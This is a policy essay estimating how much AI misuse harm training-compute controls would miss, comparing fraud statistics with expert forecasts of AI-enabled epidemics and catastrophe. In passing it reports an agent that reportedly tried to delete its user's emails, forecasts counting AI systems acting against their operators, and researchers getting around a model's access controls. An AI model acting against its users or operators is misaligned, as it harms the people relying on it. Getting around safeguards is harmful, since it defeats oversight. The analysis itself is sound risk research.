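The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into groups. Scams and impersonation account for 27, influence operations for 25 and sexual images for 12. Another 11 involve AI agents or cybersecurity, including a ransomware attack run by a language model but also an agent that reportedly tried to delete its own user's emails. Most of the rest, such as robotaxi accidents and invented legal citations, are not deliberate misuse. No group covers biological or chemical weapons.

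According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the whole database, malicious actors were behind 57% of the incidents reported in 2025, compared with 35% of all incidents. Of 426 malicious incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a category that also includes sexual images.

By this measure, training controls miss close to 100% of misuse. The share is this high partly because a database can record only past events, all of which involved models that had already been trained. We therefore cannot use the count to estimate how much harm future models might do.

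It is also a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research. After noticing fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and 14 of the 25 influence operations in the roundup are from Kosovo. The MIT AI Risk Repository adds that people submit reports voluntarily and a language model sorts them. An earlier roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) describes the record as always a fraction of what happens.

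The database records only a tiny fraction of AI-related fraud. The news site Cybernews found 132 fraud cases among the database's incidents for 2025, according to TechRound. The FBI received about 170 times as many complaints about AI-related fraud that year.

The OECD's monitor, which gathers cases from news articles, counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Part of the growth may come from journalists writing more about AI. The OECD (2025) noted in October that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. Mylius, who works on sorting the incidents, is helping to adapt methods from disease surveillance to correct for this kind of noise, according to TIME.

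### Counting money

The AI-related fraud that the FBI has counted involved existing models, so training controls would miss all of it. They might prevent some future losses, though, if better models make fraud and hacking easier.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in May and June 2026. They were asked to imagine one future in which progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which progress is rapid and AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

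If a training control could turn rapid AI progress into slow progress, it would prevent $24 billion of the $70 billion in losses expected with rapid progress and miss the other 66%. These totals include crime that has nothing to do with AI. If we exclude the $21 billion that criminals already took in 2025 and assume that AI causes all the growth since then, the control would miss 51%, because losses would still grow by $25 billion with slow progress.

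### Counting deaths

The same experts answered very differently about catastrophes. The table shows how much of each risk under rapid progress would disappear if progress were slow.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Part that needs rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 34% |
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 92% |
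| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 80% |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the extra 0.92 percentage points of risk by 2030 mean over 7 million expected deaths. No plausible amount of fraud would do comparable harm. A control that kept progress slow would miss two thirds of the cybercrime but only 8% of the catastrophic risk by 2030.

These figures are the most favourable case for training controls. No existing rule would keep AI progress slow, and the forecasts of catastrophe include accidents and AI systems acting against their operators, which are not misuse. Slow and rapid progress may also differ in other ways that affect the risk.

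Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 and showed them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

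By these estimates, all the pragmatic measures together would miss about 57% of the risk. The survey left the experts to imagine the measures themselves, so they may not have had strict limits on training in mind.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Biology has the most useful forecasts for a worked example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

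| Scenario | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, governments would require the most capable models to stay closed and to have protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests. They would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures remove 89% of the added risk, and neither limits training compute.

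The forecasts are rough. The median forecast is lower for a world in which half of non-experts can make a live virus than for one in which AI does well on a written test, though the first sounds far more dangerous. The forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025.

Taken literally, the study implies that the yearly risk has already risen to about 1.5%. The later laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that figure, because novices with access to o3 and similar models did little better than novices with only the internet. Forecasters who knew that might have considered the test less important.

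In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group by combining the number of people with the necessary skills, the proportion who would try, their chance of success and the likely death toll. The estimated yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI can help create satisfactory attack plans and a randomised trial shows that it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

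Expected deaths then rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and predicted a smaller rise, from 2,000 to 8,000.

According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons.

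### A worked example

Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and we value each life at $10 million. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and for one that kills 10 million, the expected harm is:

- 0.012 × 100,000 × $10 million = $12 billion a year
- 0.012 × 10 million × $10 million = $1.2 trillion a year

AI-related fraud reported to the FBI cost about $0.9 billion in 2025, so the smaller epidemic outweighs it by a factor of 13 and the larger one by a factor of more than 1,300. The comparison is uneven because the epidemic deaths could be anywhere in the world, while the FBI counts mostly American losses and misses many of those. Even if the true cost of AI-related fraud were ten times as high, at $9 billion, the smaller epidemic would still outweigh it.

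The comparison also depends on the value placed on a life. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or about $8 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard uses $220 billion for 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million each. At the lower value, the smaller epidemic costs $2.6 billion a year, about three times the reported fraud.

Saeri and colleagues use a scale that puts a million deaths in the same category as losses of $100 billion, which would imply only $100,000 per death. At that value, fraud would outweigh the smaller epidemic. But they caution that the harms within a category may not be equivalent.

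### Whether a good enough model already exists

We calculate the share of expected harm that training controls miss, assuming existing models are enough for all the fraud. The columns differ in how much of the biological risk existing models can already cause and in how much of the remaining risk the controls prevent.

| Yearly harm from fraud and from the epidemic | Existing models cause none; controls prevent all | Existing models cause none; controls prevent half | Existing models cause half; controls prevent half of the rest | Existing models cause all |
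|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion and $12 billion | 7% | 53% | 77% | 100% |
| $9 billion and $12 billion | 43% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| $0.9 billion and $1.2 trillion | 0.1% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

If the controls prevent half of the harm from future models, making the epidemic 100 times deadlier lowers the share of expected harm that the controls miss only from 53% to 50%. Whether existing models are already sufficient matters much more, because it can raise that share to 100%. The death toll makes a big difference only if the controls work almost perfectly.

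The two biological studies imply shares at opposite ends of the table. Existing models, probably including the best open-weight ones, already meet the condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so by that measure training controls would miss all of the expected harm. No public trial has shown that any model meets Righetti's condition. If none does, the risk comes from future models, and the controls could prevent some of it.

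Existing models may also be enough for some people but not others. *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) mentions five cases in which, according to Anthropic, researchers used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Some got around access controls and hid sensitive parts of their work. These researchers were already skilled and were using existing models, though it is unclear whether any of them meant to build a weapon.

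The columns that assume the controls prevent half or all of the harm from future models are probably optimistic, because a control may only delay an ability. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at the end of 2027 and a control delays it by one year. If we count harm over the five years to the end of 2031, the delay removes one of four years of risk, so the upstream reach is 25%. With expected harm of $0.9 billion from fraud and $12 billion from the epidemic, the controls miss 77% of the total even if no existing model is dangerous. Current thresholds don't forbid any training run, so they probably miss more.

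### How much weight rare catastrophes deserve

Critics can object that this kind of calculation gives a guess more weight than a measurement. The FBI has counted thousands of fraud victims, but no such count exists for AI-assisted epidemics. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous death toll gives a large number that can't be checked against any track record. In Righetti's model, the top of the range for expected deaths is about 250 times the bottom.

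Specialists may also exaggerate the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The median biorisk expert gave 10.25%, a higher figure than about nine in ten superforecasters gave. At least two of the experts gave more than 25%.

Saeri and colleagues likewise warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than others in the field. They consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. If the epidemic risk in the example were ten times too high, the expected cost of the smaller epidemic would be $1.2 billion a year, only slightly more than reported fraud.

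AI forecasts don't resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard uses four models, whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast events that have never happened.

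Still, leaving out a risk because it is hard to estimate treats its probability as zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly too low. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

At $10 million per life, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion. If AI raises the yearly probability of such an epidemic by more than 0.09 percentage points, the added expected harm exceeds the losses from reported AI-related fraud. For an epidemic that kills 10 million, the break-even increase is 0.0009 points. A sceptic can therefore reject the forecast of 1.2 points and still give the epidemic more weight than fraud, as long as they accept an increase above the break-even level.

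### Whether it matters that the controls miss phishing

Supporters of training thresholds can reply that lawmakers wrote the rules to prevent catastrophes, so it would be unfair to judge them by the number of phishing scams they stop. The worked example supports this reply, because fraud hardly affects the total if an epidemic could kill 10 million people.

Even so, the missed share could be large. With the larger epidemic, it still ranges from 0.1% to 100%, depending on whether existing models are sufficient and how well the controls work against future ones. If we set phishing aside, the case for the controls depends entirely on how well they prevent catastrophes.

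Ordinary crime can also add up to the cost of a catastrophe. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute give a one-in-four chance that, if AI progress is rapid, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will reach at least $93 billion in 2031. That is close to the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues set for a catastrophe. They first planned to use $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

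### When catastrophes become inference-only

Sceptics of training controls argue that catastrophic misuse will eventually need only a running model too. Open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so training controls would soon miss all the harm a new ability can do.

This is true of any ability once an open model has it, but the controls still have value before then. In the worked example, delaying the smaller epidemic risk by one year would be worth $12 billion, as much as 13 years of losses from AI-related fraud at the level reported for 2025. New abilities also keep appearing, so at any time some of the harm still depends on models that nobody has trained yet.

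The argument is much stronger against relying on training controls alone. Of the safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological study, only DNA order screening still helps once people can download an equally capable model. Tabarrok concludes that AI makes preparing for pandemics more valuable, partly because companies cannot control how people use open-weight models. Better preparation would reduce deaths from an epidemic no matter which model the attacker used, or whether AI was involved at all.
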